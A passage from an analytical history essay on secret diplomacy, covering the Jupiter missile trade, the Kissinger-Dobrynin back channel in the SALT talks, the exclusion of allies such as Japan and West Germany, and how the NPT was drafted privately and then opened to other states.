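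The second explanation, a military substitute, accounts for Turkey's consent. Three Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each roughly matched the 45 Jupiters in Turkey and Italy and were much harder to destroy. But General Lauris Norstad, the departing American commander in Europe, objected that removing the Jupiters would destroy their "psychological" effect, and the Turks largely agreed. By January they had accepted Polaris in principle but were still holding out for aid and aircraft. This compensation probably did more than the submarines to win over the army. Turkey could have delayed the removal for months and was well compensated for not doing so, though it bargained without knowing how badly Kennedy needed its agreement.

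Late disclosure is the weakest of the three explanations if it means that nobody outside the talks knew. *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969, said that Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin the Jupiters would soon be gone, but denied that there was a deal. In 1974, Khrushchev's memoirs described an exchange. Sorensen acknowledged the deal in 1989, and the text of Dobrynin's cable came out in the 1990s. Yet İsmet İnönü, Turkey's prime minister during the crisis, told parliament in 1970 that his government had learned of the deal in 1963. How it found out is unclear. If he was right, Turkey knew within about a year and stayed in the alliance.

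İnönü's government could ignore its suspicions while the bargain stayed secret, but a public announcement in November 1962 would have forced it to act. The Turkish army might then have refused to cooperate, and Kennedy's critics in Congress would have had proof of a deal. Secrecy was therefore useful until April 1963, and less so afterwards because the missiles were gone.

The exclusion still did some damage. Criss concludes in *Strategic Nuclear Missiles in Turkey* that the crisis hurt relations between each superpower and its ally over future security commitments. In Turkey's case, this damage is hard to separate from the effect of Johnson's June 1964 letter to İnönü, which warned that NATO might not defend Turkey if a Turkish invasion of Cyprus provoked a Soviet attack.

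### Did the secrecy teach a false lesson?

For years most Americans believed that Kennedy had stood firm and Khrushchev had backed down. A later president who believed this might refuse to offer concessions in a crisis, or expect an opponent to give way to threats alone.

Kennedy encouraged the story that there had been no trade. Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the UN, had proposed trading the missiles during the crisis. In December 1962 a magazine article quoted an unnamed official as saying that "Adlai wanted a Munich", a reference to the 1938 agreement that gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia. Letters described by Portside indicate that the official was Kennedy himself, mocking Stevenson for advice he had secretly taken. The next month, Rusk told a Senate subcommittee that the Jupiters had no connection with Cuba. The National Security Archive (2014) complained that the Defense Department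 still would not acknowledge the missiles in its declassified records.

Defenders of the secrecy can reply that the lesson was not entirely false. Robert Kennedy did threaten force, and in his letter of 26 October Khrushchev had asked only for a promise not to invade, so he might have settled without the removal of the Jupiters. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein, whose commentary the National Security Archive reprints with the cable, think the combination of threat and concession worked where threats alone might have failed. They point out that Robert Kennedy weakened his threat by admitting that the Soviet Union would retaliate. In their view he was asking for help in avoiding a war, and the offer on Turkey made that help less painful for Khrushchev to give. A private concession saves face for the side that yields, but people who know only the public half of the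 bargain will overrate the threat.

It is harder to show that the story misled particular leaders. Johnson did not know of the bargain when he sent American troops to fight in Vietnam in 1965, but he had the support of McNamara, Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who had all been in the room when Kennedy approved the offer to Dobrynin. Ignorance of how the missile crisis had ended therefore cannot explain why those three expected results from military pressure. They could also have told Johnson about the bargain once he was president, since the Jupiters were already gone and the risk to the bargain had passed.

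## What did the Kissinger-Dobrynin channel do for arms control, and to those kept out of it?

Robert Kennedy had used his private contact with Dobrynin to settle one crisis, but President Richard Nixon used the same ambassador for years as his main link to the Soviet leaders. At their first meeting, in February 1969, Nixon told Dobrynin that he wanted the most important business between the two governments to go directly through the White House, and he put Kissinger in charge of it. From January 1971 Kissinger and Dobrynin bargained in detail over nuclear weapons, while an American delegation that did not know about their talks negotiated on the same subject in Vienna and Helsinki. In May 1972 the two governments signed their first agreements to limit long-range nuclear forces, known as SALT I after the strategic arms limitation talks.

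### Two negotiations over the same weapons

The official talks, which opened in Helsinki in November 1969, dealt with long-range missiles and the anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) meant to shoot them down. A government that expects its enemy to build a good defence has a reason to build more missiles to overwhelm it. The Soviet Union was rapidly adding land-based missiles and missile submarines. The United States had stopped adding launchers, but it was preparing to fit its missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each hit a separate target. It also planned up to twelve ABM sites under its Safeguard programme, while the Soviet Union had one limited system around Moscow.

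In December 1970 the Soviet Union formally proposed a treaty on ABMs alone, leaving offensive missiles for later. Some American officials liked the idea, since neither side would feel much need for extra missiles once defences were strictly limited. Nixon and Kissinger refused because Safeguard, the American ABM system, was the main thing they could trade for a halt to the Soviet build-up, and Congress was already reluctant to fund Safeguard.

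Kissinger took a compromise to the Soviet embassy on 9 January 1971. According to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, an essay based on Nixon's White House tapes, he offered an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union did not start building any new land-based missiles until the two sides had negotiated a formal limit on offensive weapons. The United States would make a proposal about submarine missiles later. The leaders would exchange letters setting out this framework, and the delegations would work out the details. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, agreed in principle in February, but Dobrynin did not bring a firm acceptance until late April.

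William Hyland, a member of Kissinger's staff, later recalled that Kissinger had planned that January to move both SALT and the talks on Berlin's status into his private channel while signalling to China that Washington was ready for a significant move. His recollection appears in the source notes to the Office of the Historian's *A Key Point in Our Relationship*. Secretary of State William Rogers, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird, and Gerard Smith, who led both the SALT delegation and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, would normally have handled such negotiations but did not know the channel existed.

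Nixon and Kissinger feared leaks, and they thought officials who favoured compromise would accept terms that endangered American security. Nixon also wanted the credit for any agreement. Smith wanted a deal at least as much as Nixon did, unlike the spoilers Pruitt and Wanis-St. John had in mind. Secrecy kept him from pushing for terms Nixon disliked.

### Semenov's boat trip

At dinner on 4 May 1971, Vladimir Semenov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister who led the delegation in Vienna, spoke to Smith from a written brief that linked restraint on land-based missiles to an ABM agreement. Two days later, two of his junior colleagues took an American delegate, Raymond Garthoff, aside and urged the United States to respond favourably. The following Sunday, Semenov spent five hours on a boat with Smith discussing the details. Smith took this for a new Soviet proposal and thought he could reach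 an agreement on it. It closely resembled an offer Kissinger had made to Dobrynin months earlier, which Smith had never heard of.

Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May to complain. In the transcript, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, he said that Smith now expected to give Semenov a formal answer, and that he could not tell his colleagues they had misunderstood the Soviet position because "no one knows I have talked with you". Dobrynin replied that Semenov had no authority to make an offer and that his delegation was only fishing. He claimed the delegation knew nothing about the private talks, but also said Semenov had been told in Moscow not to talk, which suggests that Semenov knew something.

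Dobrynin then read from Semenov's report. Semenov said he had kept to the existing Soviet position, under which the two sides would settle the missile freeze after the ABM agreement. Smith had understood that they would conclude both at the same time.

It is unclear whether the Soviet government planned this. Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith*, a profile that draws on the official records, describes it as deliberate. In that account, the Kremlin told Semenov about the private talks, and he tried to get a better deal in the front channel. But Semenov may just have talked too much. Dobrynin, who called him a friend, said Semenov was well known for his ability to talk for five hours about anything.

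The two channels gave Soviet officials an advantage. They could offer Smith something Kissinger had already rejected, and Nixon and Kissinger believed they did. They could also see how Smith reacted to an idea before committing themselves to it through Dobrynin. Kissinger could see the discrepancies from Smith's reports, but he could not correct Smith without revealing the secret channel. In Farrell and Gibbons's terms, Soviet officials were speaking to two listeners who could not openly compare what they heard.

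Nixon's wish for credit was another weakness. When he asked on 6 May why Semenov was telling Smith these things, his deputy national security adviser, Alexander Haig, said the Russians wanted to deny him the credit and did not want him re-elected. Haig had no evidence for this. But if a president cares so much about who announces a breakthrough, the other side can pressure him merely by talking to his official negotiator.

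The Soviet leaders also seem to have had more help with the text than Kissinger, who was working with Nixon and a few aides. Dobrynin told Kissinger on 13 May that, for the first time in his nine years in the job, his whole government was working on each sentence.

### What "together with" meant

Kissinger wanted a written commitment to conclude the ABM treaty and the missile freeze at the same time. On 12 May Dobrynin brought him a draft letter that dropped a Soviet condition about confining ABMs to the defence of national capitals. But it committed the two sides only to having the freeze "discussed", and Kissinger wanted "worked on". Dobrynin warned that another change would mean two more weeks' delay, and suggested recording his explanation in an oral note instead. Nixon was unhappy that he could get nothing more formal, but he accepted it.

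On 20 May Nixon announced on television that the two governments would concentrate that year on an ABM agreement and that, "together with" concluding it, they would agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. This could mean that the delegations would negotiate both subjects in parallel, or that they would finish the ABM treaty first, then quickly settle the freeze on offensive weapons and sign the two together. The Americans took the first view, but within days the Soviet delegation in Vienna was taking the second.

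The delegations also disagreed about when the freeze would start, which improvements to existing missiles it would allow and whether it covered submarines. They needed another year to turn the breakthrough into agreements. Kissinger pressed Dobrynin and told the American ambassador in Bonn, Kenneth Rush, to drag out the four-power talks over Berlin as extra leverage. Garrity and Mahan report that Kissinger had earlier been prepared to stall those talks even though the delay might bring down Willy Brandt's West German government. An allied government could therefore have fallen because of a quarrel over a private understanding to which it was not a party.

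Nixon and Kissinger told the excluded officials on 19 May, the day before the announcement. Kissinger saw Smith early in the morning so that Smith could not warn Rogers before Nixon spoke to him. In February, Nixon had made a vague remark to Rogers about "writing a letter or something", and he now cited that conversation as proof that he had consulted him. Rogers said little but was clearly upset, and Nixon's chief of staff spent much of the day soothing him. Laird warned that the prospect of an agreement would make it harder to get money for Safeguard. Nixon had feared that one of the officials might resign or leak his own version of events, but none resigned.

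Kissinger told Nixon that Smith had reacted very positively. Smith remembered the meeting differently in his memoir, *Doubletalk*. He tried to make the best of it by saying that the product counted, not the process, but also pointed out several ambiguities, including the lack of any freeze on submarine missiles. In a note written that day, which Arms Control Wonk quotes, he described "how loose the drafting was" and recorded telling Kissinger that he could take no responsibility for it.

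Unlike most excluded parties, Smith left a record of his advice. He identified a gap that the negotiators then spent a year trying to close, but he did so too late to change the statement Nixon was about to read on television. Kissinger could have shown Smith the draft in late April, since Dobrynin had accepted the main bargain by then. This would have carried some risk of a leak, but it would have given Kissinger three weeks of expert criticism.

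### The submarine missiles

A freeze on land-based missiles alone would have let the Soviet Union put more of its effort into submarines, which it was building quickly, so the Americans wanted submarine missiles included. On 11 April 1972, after a dinner with Semenov, Smith reported to Kissinger that he had detected no movement on the subject and that Semenov had called the American demand "artificial" (Smith, 1972, *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*). In the same message, Smith said he had assured Semenov, with Washington's authorisation, that the White House did not intend to hold back part of the agreement for the Moscow summit in May.

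Later that month Kissinger went secretly to Moscow and discussed the agreements with the Soviet leaders. He and Nixon then settled the final details at the summit, including how to count missile submarines, without Smith and his delegation in the room. Smith had learned from a news ticker the previous October that Nixon might discuss SALT in Moscow, and had complained to Kissinger that he looked like a fool in front of Semenov. In the official American record of the talks, published by the Office of the Historian, the editor writes that the messages between Smith and Kissinger often show "a dialogue of miscommunication".

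The final text allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines with 950 launchers, and the United States 44 submarines with 710. Either side could reach its maximum only by retiring older missiles. Critics in the Senate objected to the unequal numbers, and Congress asked that any future treaty set U.S. limits no lower than the Soviet Union's.

The private channel was probably not the main cause of this imbalance. The Soviet Union was already building the submarines, and the United States had no new ones due during the five years of the freeze. Smith's delegation would have faced the same problem. But American bargaining power shrank as the talks went on, so the United States may have got somewhat worse terms by leaving the question of submarines vague in 1971 and returning to it in 1972.

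### Smith's complaint and Kissinger's answer

Smith called Nixon and Kissinger's involvement a "random process of high-level and somewhat erratic participation". He and other supporters of arms control thought the White House could not master the technical details while also running the rest of foreign policy. They believed it had missed opportunities as a result, above all the chance to stop MIRVs.

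The private channel was not much to blame for the failure to ban MIRVs. A member of the delegation told the broadcaster WGBH that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have accepted a ban on testing them. But the American proposal did not ban production, so the United States, which had already tested MIRVs, could have kept making them while the Soviet Union could not have begun testing. The delegation asked for permission to add a production ban, but Washington refused.

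Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep the American lead. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* argues that they sought both an arms control agreement and a continued build-up, and that the resulting agreement spurred the arms race. A fully informed delegation would have received the same refusal.

In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, a later essay defending the channel, Kissinger estimates that the official delegations and the interagency system behind them conducted at least 90 per cent of the SALT negotiations. He says that he and Dobrynin stepped in when the two governments, or the American agencies, were deadlocked, and that he worked from options the agencies had prepared. He also claims that the channel worked best while officials did not know about it. During that time, he says, negotiators moved towards what seemed achievable because nobody wanted the blame for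 failure. Once the departments knew that Kissinger would break any deadlock, they took extreme positions and left him to make the concessions.

This is a real argument for keeping one's own officials out, but it also implies the method works only until they find out. Kissinger admits that "the procedural and human cost was high" and says the arrangement should not be a precedent. His 90 per cent figure is hard to assess, because a small share of the meetings can include most of the important decisions. He also writes that he and Dobrynin avoided misunderstandings, although each kept his own notes. That may be true of the words they used, but their governments spent months disagreeing about what "together with" meant.

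In *At the Summit, Achieving Détente*, the historian Richard Moss finds that the channel could both speed up and slow down negotiations, and that each side used it to play on the other's anxieties. He calls back channels "not a panacea" because lasting success needed some basis for agreement, and the areas where the two governments could agree had begun to shrink before 1974. The Office of the Historian gives the channel more credit, calling it key to progress on the most difficult issues.

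Both views fit the evidence on SALT. Kissinger and Dobrynin made the basic trade between limits on defensive and offensive weapons while the agencies in Washington were still arguing about it, but the two men wrote it down badly.

Some of the excluded officials fared better than others afterwards. To limit the damage from unresolved points in the Moscow agreements, Nixon and Kissinger supported every new strategic weapons programme that Laird and the Joint Chiefs of Staff promoted. They also purged Smith's agency. The Pentagon could have turned senators against the agreements, but Smith's small agency had little power to obstruct anything.

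### How Japan learned of the opening to China

In the same months, Nixon and Kissinger were secretly approaching the People's Republic of China, also without telling Rogers. Washington still recognised the rival government on Taiwan as the government of China, and Japan had followed this policy even though many Japanese wanted normal relations with Beijing.

Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing on 9 July 1971. On the evening of 15 July Nixon announced the trip on television and said he would visit China himself. The Japanese called the announcement the "Nixon shock". Their prime minister, Satō Eisaku, had learned of it only minutes before the broadcast.

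The new policy did Japan little harm, and much of the Japanese public welcomed better relations with China. The way Satō found out did more damage, because he had defended the American position at home for years and now appeared not to know what his closest ally was doing. This is a fairly clear case of damage from exclusion alone, since Tokyo had much less reason to object to the terms than to being left out.

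Japan could not block the American opening to China, but it was free to negotiate with Beijing itself. In autumn 1971, Satō supported Washington's failed attempt to keep Taiwan's seat at the United Nations. His successor, Tanaka Kakuei, went to Beijing in September 1972 and established diplomatic relations, more than six years before the United States did.

Other disputes besides the secrecy strained relations between the United States and Japan. A month after the China announcement, Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold and put a surcharge on imports, again with almost no warning. The two governments were also quarrelling over textiles. The alliance survived, and the United States returned Okinawa to Japan in May 1972.

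Nixon had good reasons to hide the trip itself. Four former ambassadors had warned him that an opening to China risked war with the Soviet Union, and opponents in Washington could have mobilised against it. But these reasons were much weaker once Kissinger had left Beijing with an agreed announcement. An envoy could have told Satō the day before it was made public, at the risk of the news leaking a few hours early.

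In May, when Beijing was the outsider, Nixon and Kissinger had discussed telling the Chinese about the coming SALT announcement and assuring them that arms control was not aimed at them. The opening to China also helped SALT. By Kissinger's account, Soviet-American relations, including plans for the summit, moved forward quickly after Nixon announced his visit to Beijing.

### Britain helps to write the American reply

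At the Moscow summit in May 1972, Soviet leaders gave Nixon a draft in which the two countries would renounce the use of nuclear weapons. NATO relied on the threat to use them if larger Soviet conventional forces attacked western Europe, so the promise would have undermined its defence plans. It might also have made it easier for Moscow to act against China. Kissinger did not want to accept the proposal, but Nixon did not want to rebuff the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. A second Soviet draft followed that summer.

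Kissinger turned to the British for help with a reply to the Soviet proposals. On 10 August 1972 Sir Thomas Brimelow, a senior British diplomat, went to the White House and helped Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt draft it. Brimelow's record, published by the National Security Archive, uses the British code name for the project, Hullabaloo. Kissinger told Brimelow that he had consulted no other NATO government and that no American official outside the White House knew of the Soviet proposals, which excluded even the secretary of state.

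Brimelow thought it would be better not to pursue the idea, because any text that Moscow could accept was likely to weaken confidence in the American deterrent. But he doubted that he could dissuade the White House, so he concluded that Britain should make the reply as harmless as possible.

Britain had another reason to keep Kissinger's secret, since it was asking for his help in modernising its own nuclear missiles. That same day, American officials gave Patrick Nairne, a British defence official, four options for doing so. The British papers treat this as a separate issue.

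Kissinger asked the British to keep the Soviet drafts in the office of the cabinet secretary, Sir Burke Trend, and not to distribute copies. Trend sent records of the talks to the foreign and defence secretaries anyway, "in formal breach" of Kissinger's conditions. The collaboration continued into 1973. On 19 April, Kissinger met Trend, Brimelow and the ambassador for four and a half hours at the British embassy in Washington, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973).

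Nixon and Brezhnev signed the resulting agreement on 22 June 1973. They promised to avoid military confrontations and to consult each other urgently if a risk of nuclear war arose between them or with another country, but they did not renounce nuclear weapons. Article VI of the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1973) leaves alliance obligations and the right of self-defence unaffected. This was much safer for NATO than the Soviet draft, and Brimelow had pressed from the start for language reaffirming American treaty commitments. Bringing in one ally helped protect the interests of the others, but they still resented being excluded.

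### France, West Germany and the fear of condominium

Kissinger told reporters that he had consulted a number of NATO allies in advance. But a West German cabinet minister told the journalist Robert Kleiman that Washington had informed only Brandt, President Georges Pompidou of France and the British prime minister, Edward Heath, in the final stages of the negotiation, and had sworn them to secrecy (Kleiman 1973, *The Real Question…Europe's Security*). Brandt kept the secret even from his own foreign and defence ministers, and sent Washington comments on the text without advice from the people who knew most about it.

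The minister was wrong about Heath, whose officials had been working on the text for ten months. The West Germans were angry at being consulted late, and did not know that Britain had been consulted from the beginning.

West Germans feared that the Americans would now have to consult Moscow before defending them. Their officials had made similar complaints about superpower bargaining over the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The foreign minister, Walter Scheel, made a surprise trip to Washington on 11 July, and the defence minister, Georg Leber, followed within a week. Leber came home with assurances that the agreement would cease to apply if the East attacked a NATO member, and that an attack on one member would still count as an attack on all. These added little to Article VI of the agreement, but the West Germans needed them because they had taken no part in writing the text and did not trust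 its general wording.

France also had an objection beyond the text itself, which no clause about NATO could answer. Kleiman notes that Washington had now promised to consult Moscow about the danger of nuclear war anywhere in the world, after refusing France and Britain the same when President Charles de Gaulle repeatedly proposed it between 1958 and 1962. Italy's ambassador also worried about the emphasis on two powers, and Pignatti (1973), in *Telegram by Ambassador Pignatti to Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, raised the question of an autonomous European defence.

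The fear of a condominium was exaggerated, but it had some basis. Brezhnev spoke of the two powers' "special responsibility" for world peace. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the two powers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their shared dominance. The Soviet Union had made a much more blatant offer in July 1970, when it proposed joint action, including retaliation, against any other nuclear power that planned or launched a "provocative" attack. But Washington immediately rejected the offer and told its NATO allies about it, so that nobody would hear of it elsewhere and suspect a secret arrangement.

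Governments can more easily tell allies about an offer they have refused than about a draft they may sign. Still, the White House already knew in 1973 that excluding allies would offend them. Kissinger himself had written in 1961 that separate talks between Western leaders and Moscow inherently created distrust in the alliance.

### How long the agreements lasted

| Agreement | How long it lasted | Why it ended |
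|---|---|---|
| Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, 1972 | Five years, to October 1977, then informal observance into the 1980s | The two sides had always meant it to be temporary. In 1986 President Reagan announced that the SALT limits would no longer guide American forces, citing Soviet violations |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Almost 30 years, to June 2002 | President George W. Bush withdrew so that the United States could build defences against smaller nuclear powers |
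| Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | No end date, and neither side has formally withdrawn | It lost most of its practical importance after the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 |

None of these agreements ended because someone exposed a secret. The Interim Agreement suffered most from weaknesses in its text, which allowed the Soviet Union to modernise its largest missiles and both sides to add warheads. These gaps made arms control easier for critics to attack.

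The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War offended most NATO members because of the way its drafters worked, even though they had taken care to protect the alliance. Four months after the signing, Nixon's government put American forces on worldwide alert to deter Soviet intervention in the Middle East, with hardly any notice to its allies. Kissinger later judged that the agreement had done little good.

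The ABM Treaty lasted longest. By Kissinger's own account, Smith's delegation and the regular system conducted almost all of the ABM negotiations. Their careful work probably helped the treaty last, though it also lasted because Congress did not want to pay for the defences that the treaty restricted.

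## How did two-power talks lead to nuclear treaties that other states joined?

The SALT agreements limited only American and Soviet weapons, so Washington and Moscow could settle the terms between themselves. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons required other governments to promise not to build any. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers, and all other members give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. American and Soviet diplomats wrote the central articles in private, then let other governments change much of the rest. According to *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (Squassoni, 2021), 57 states had joined by the end of 1970, and the treaty now has 191 parties.

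### The test ban of 1963

American, British and Soviet negotiators had been trying since 1958 to ban all nuclear tests. They disagreed most over inspections, which the Americans wanted because underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes. In July 1963 Averell Harriman, Lord Hailsham and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, met in Moscow. Within eleven days they had agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Their governments signed this Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August and invited all other states to join, but gave them no chance to change the text.

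The meeting was public knowledge, so it was not strictly a back channel. The three powers made one adjustment for a government that was not at the talks. West Germany did not recognise East Germany, and feared that signing the same treaty would look like recognition. The three powers gave the treaty three official keepers, in Washington, London and Moscow, so that a government could sign in whichever capital recognised it. About a hundred other states signed that year.

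France and China refused to join the treaty. President Kennedy had hinted to President de Gaulle that France might get technical help if it stopped testing in the atmosphere, but de Gaulle wanted an independent force. China, which was preparing its first test, called the treaty a fraud. China had some reason to feel targeted, since Kennedy had told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would help limit China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

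The treaty survived these refusals because American and Soviet tests had produced most of the fallout. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would be weakened much more if the wrong country stayed out. American officials already had particular countries in mind. The administrative history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) records that in November 1964 its director, William Foster, wanted to try again for a complete test ban, partly because it might force India, Israel, Sweden and others to make up their minds.

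### The fleet that NATO gave up

French and Chinese nuclear tests had led officials in Washington to debate whether to stop every new nuclear power, allow a few more allies to have the bomb, or learn to live with many nuclear states (Dalton 2026, *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*). Their plan for West Germany, the Multilateral Force, fell between these options. It would have been a fleet of ships armed with American Polaris missiles, owned and crewed jointly by several NATO countries. West Germany would have had a part in nuclear defence without a bomb of its own.

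Soviet leaders thought the fleet would bring West Germany closer to having a bomb. In 1965 the United States submitted a draft treaty to the front channel, an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva that the two powers chaired together, and the Soviet Union submitted its own to the UN General Assembly. The American draft left room for a shared NATO force, which the Soviet draft banned along with much of NATO's existing nuclear cooperation.

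In late September 1966 Gromyko and Secretary of State Dean Rusk agreed to look for common wording, and a small group of their diplomats worked on it in New York. By December they had the core of the treaty, a promise by each nuclear power not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". This wording covered alliances as well as countries, so it ruled out the fleet.

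The American concession was smaller than it looked. President Johnson had stopped pressing allies to join the fleet in December 1964, when he issued guidelines on NATO's nuclear defence, included in a collection of documents from NATO. By 1966 he was giving up a plan that few allies besides West Germany still wanted, so most of the loss fell on West Germany.

The Soviet Union gave up trying to ban NATO's existing nuclear arrangements. American bombs stayed in western Europe for allied aircraft to carry in wartime, and NATO set up a group in which allies could discuss nuclear planning. The draft articles mentioned neither. American officials gave the allies a written interpretation stating that storing bombs in Europe was not a transfer and that the treaty would no longer apply if NATO decided to go to war. They also showed it to Soviet diplomats, who did not challenge it. The administration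 sent the interpretations to the Senate in July 1968, after the first states had signed, so for neutral signatories the arrangement came close to a side deal.

### What the allies knew, and what they wanted

West Germany knew a good deal about the talks by early 1967. A chronology published by the National Security Archive lists meetings between American and West German officials on 26 and 27 January, and shows that the United States had given West Germany a summary of the American draft interpretations. On 28 January Willy Brandt, then foreign minister, told German journalists that the Americans had kept his government adequately informed. A month later Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger complained of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers, a complaint much like the fear of a superpower condominium in 1973. Both men had a point, because West Germany saw the wording months before the Geneva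 committee did, but only after the superpowers had nearly settled the articles that affected it most.

*The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany*, an April 1967 paper by American officials held by the National Security Archive, traced all of Bonn's objections to "one basic unspoken consideration": West Germans did not want to give up access to nuclear weapons forever while Moscow blocked German reunification. They saw little benefit in the treaty but expected enormous pressure to sign. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, which also holds the paper, it lists West German suggestions that Washington had already included in the draft treaty.

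In public, Bonn talked more about industry. It feared that foreign inspectors would learn commercial secrets from West German plants while plants in the nuclear states went uninspected. Italy shared this worry and did not want an indefinite commitment. In 1965 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had proposed that non-nuclear states renounce the bomb only for a limited period.

India lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb two years later. Indian diplomats wanted protection against China and objected to a treaty that imposed duties on countries without nuclear weapons and almost none on those that had them. They also wanted to keep the right to set off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals.

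### The blank article and how others filled it

The United States and the Soviet Union still could not agree on inspection. According to the NonPro Archive's *Status of the nonproliferation treaty negotiations* (2023), a summary of an American intelligence memorandum, Soviet diplomats at first refused to submit an incomplete text but became willing after consulting their allies. On 24 August 1967 the two governments gave the Geneva committee separate but identical drafts, with Article III, on inspection, left blank.

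The dispute was over who would inspect nuclear facilities in western Europe. West Germany, Italy, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg belonged to Euratom, a nuclear energy community with its own inspectors. The Soviet Union wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a worldwide body in Vienna, to carry out the inspections, because otherwise American allies would be inspecting one another. A history that the U.S. State Department released in 2018, which has a section headed "NATO impasse", dates Euratom's five principles on inspection to 24 October 1967 and a new American proposal to 2 November.

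In January 1968 the superpowers agreed that non-nuclear members would accept IAEA inspection but could negotiate the arrangements "either individually or together with other States". Euratom could therefore keep its inspectors, and the IAEA would check their work. Johnson had offered the previous December to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, and Britain did the same, which partly answered the complaint about unequal treatment.

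| Subject | Identical drafts, August 1967 | Treaty signed in July 1968 | Who pressed for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Blank | IAEA inspection, which states could arrange as a group | Euratom members |
| Peaceful use | A right to nuclear energy and to exchange information | Members must also help to share equipment and materials, and the benefits of peaceful explosions | Mexico, Italy, Nigeria and others |
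| Disarmament | A hope in the preamble | A duty to negotiate "in good faith" | Mexico, Sweden, India and others |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, then a conference to decide on extension | Italy, West Germany and others |

The UN General Assembly endorsed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. On 1 July the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 59 other states signed it.

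Other governments had changed much of the treaty, but the two articles drafted in New York kept their August wording. Governments with more power to block the treaty also got more of the changes they wanted. The Soviet Union wanted West Germany's signature above all, so Bonn and its Euratom partners could hold out for an inspection system they liked. India had much less leverage. In a document found by the historian Balazs Szalontai, a Soviet diplomat at the UN said that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian bomb "would not cause any serious international tension". India got a promise of disarmament negotiations but no guarantee against China, and never signed. West Germany signed in November 1969, after Brandt became chancellor, and ratified in 1975.

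Drafting in private and then opening the text to amendment, a practice some people now want to copy for AI, suited this problem well. Arguing about NATO's fleet in front of the neutral states would have made it harder for Moscow to tacitly accept the alliance's other arrangements. The superpowers also closed only a small part of the text to amendment, so they still had plenty to offer the other states.

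### Collusion and a bargain

Scholars have usually described the NPT either as a cartel, in which the nuclear powers forced an unequal rule on everyone else, or as a grand bargain, in which other states gave up the bomb for help with nuclear energy and a promise of disarmament. Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the treaty needs both coercion and a bargain, because the superpowers have to force some states to comply but can manage this only if most comply willingly.

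Some invented figures show why. Suppose 40 countries could build a bomb, each superpower would gain 15 units if none did, and each would lose half a unit for every resisting country the two coerced. If all 40 resisted, coercing them would lose each superpower 20 units, more than the 15 it would gain. If a bargain satisfied 34 of the countries, each superpower would lose only 3 units by coercing the other six.

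The superpowers must also act together. If one punishes a country while the other supplies it, the first achieves little and loses influence to the second. The bargain also depends on enforcement, because a country is unlikely to give up the bomb if it expects its neighbour to get away with building one.

Coe and Vaynman call the superpowers' cooperation collusion because the two reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain states. They argue that the superpowers could have colluded in the 1950s, but that each then saw advantages in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons. The superpowers changed their minds because France and China became more difficult allies once they had the bomb.

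To test the theory, the study documents how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the treaty, and compiles data on how they reacted when states failed to join or comply. These reactions were consistent with the theory's predictions. The study concludes that the treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, whereas earlier studies had found little effect.

The data are better evidence that the superpowers cooperated than of how many states they kept from getting nuclear weapons. Estimates of that number depend on which forecast is compared with today's nine nuclear states. People often use Kennedy's warning in 1963 that as many as 25 more might appear within a decade. Squassoni notes that the US Defense Department predicted that year that eight more would appear, for a total of twelve, and by that forecast the treaty prevented far fewer.

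In a review in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes the account of why collusion began. He thinks the main cause was the Soviet Union's new ability to strike the United States, which made sharing weapons with allies too dangerous for Washington. In his view, both sides also wanted to stabilise Europe, and Moscow was always more concerned about Germany than about China. In the same forum, Elisabeth Roehrlich asks how the theory explains earlier cooperation, such as the 1963 test ban.

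Nuti's argument fits the drafting in 1966 better, since the hardest bargaining was over West Germany. It is a weaker objection to the claim that enforcement required both superpowers, though he also shows how uneven enforcement was. The Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 test of a nuclear device, because West Germany had already signed and a nuclear India might help balance China.

### What it costs to bring each state in

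In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier (2008) asks why the superpowers made separate deals with individual countries when they had a treaty open to all. He treats the nuclear powers as a single buyer of each country's right to build a bomb.

In his model, each country has one rival. If one country arms and its rival does not, the armed country gains z and the rival loses z. Arming costs c. The nuclear powers offer a payment a for joining and impose a penalty d for staying out. A country will join and disarm if a is at least z − c − d. For example, if z = 10, c = 4 and d = 2, the payment must be at least 4.

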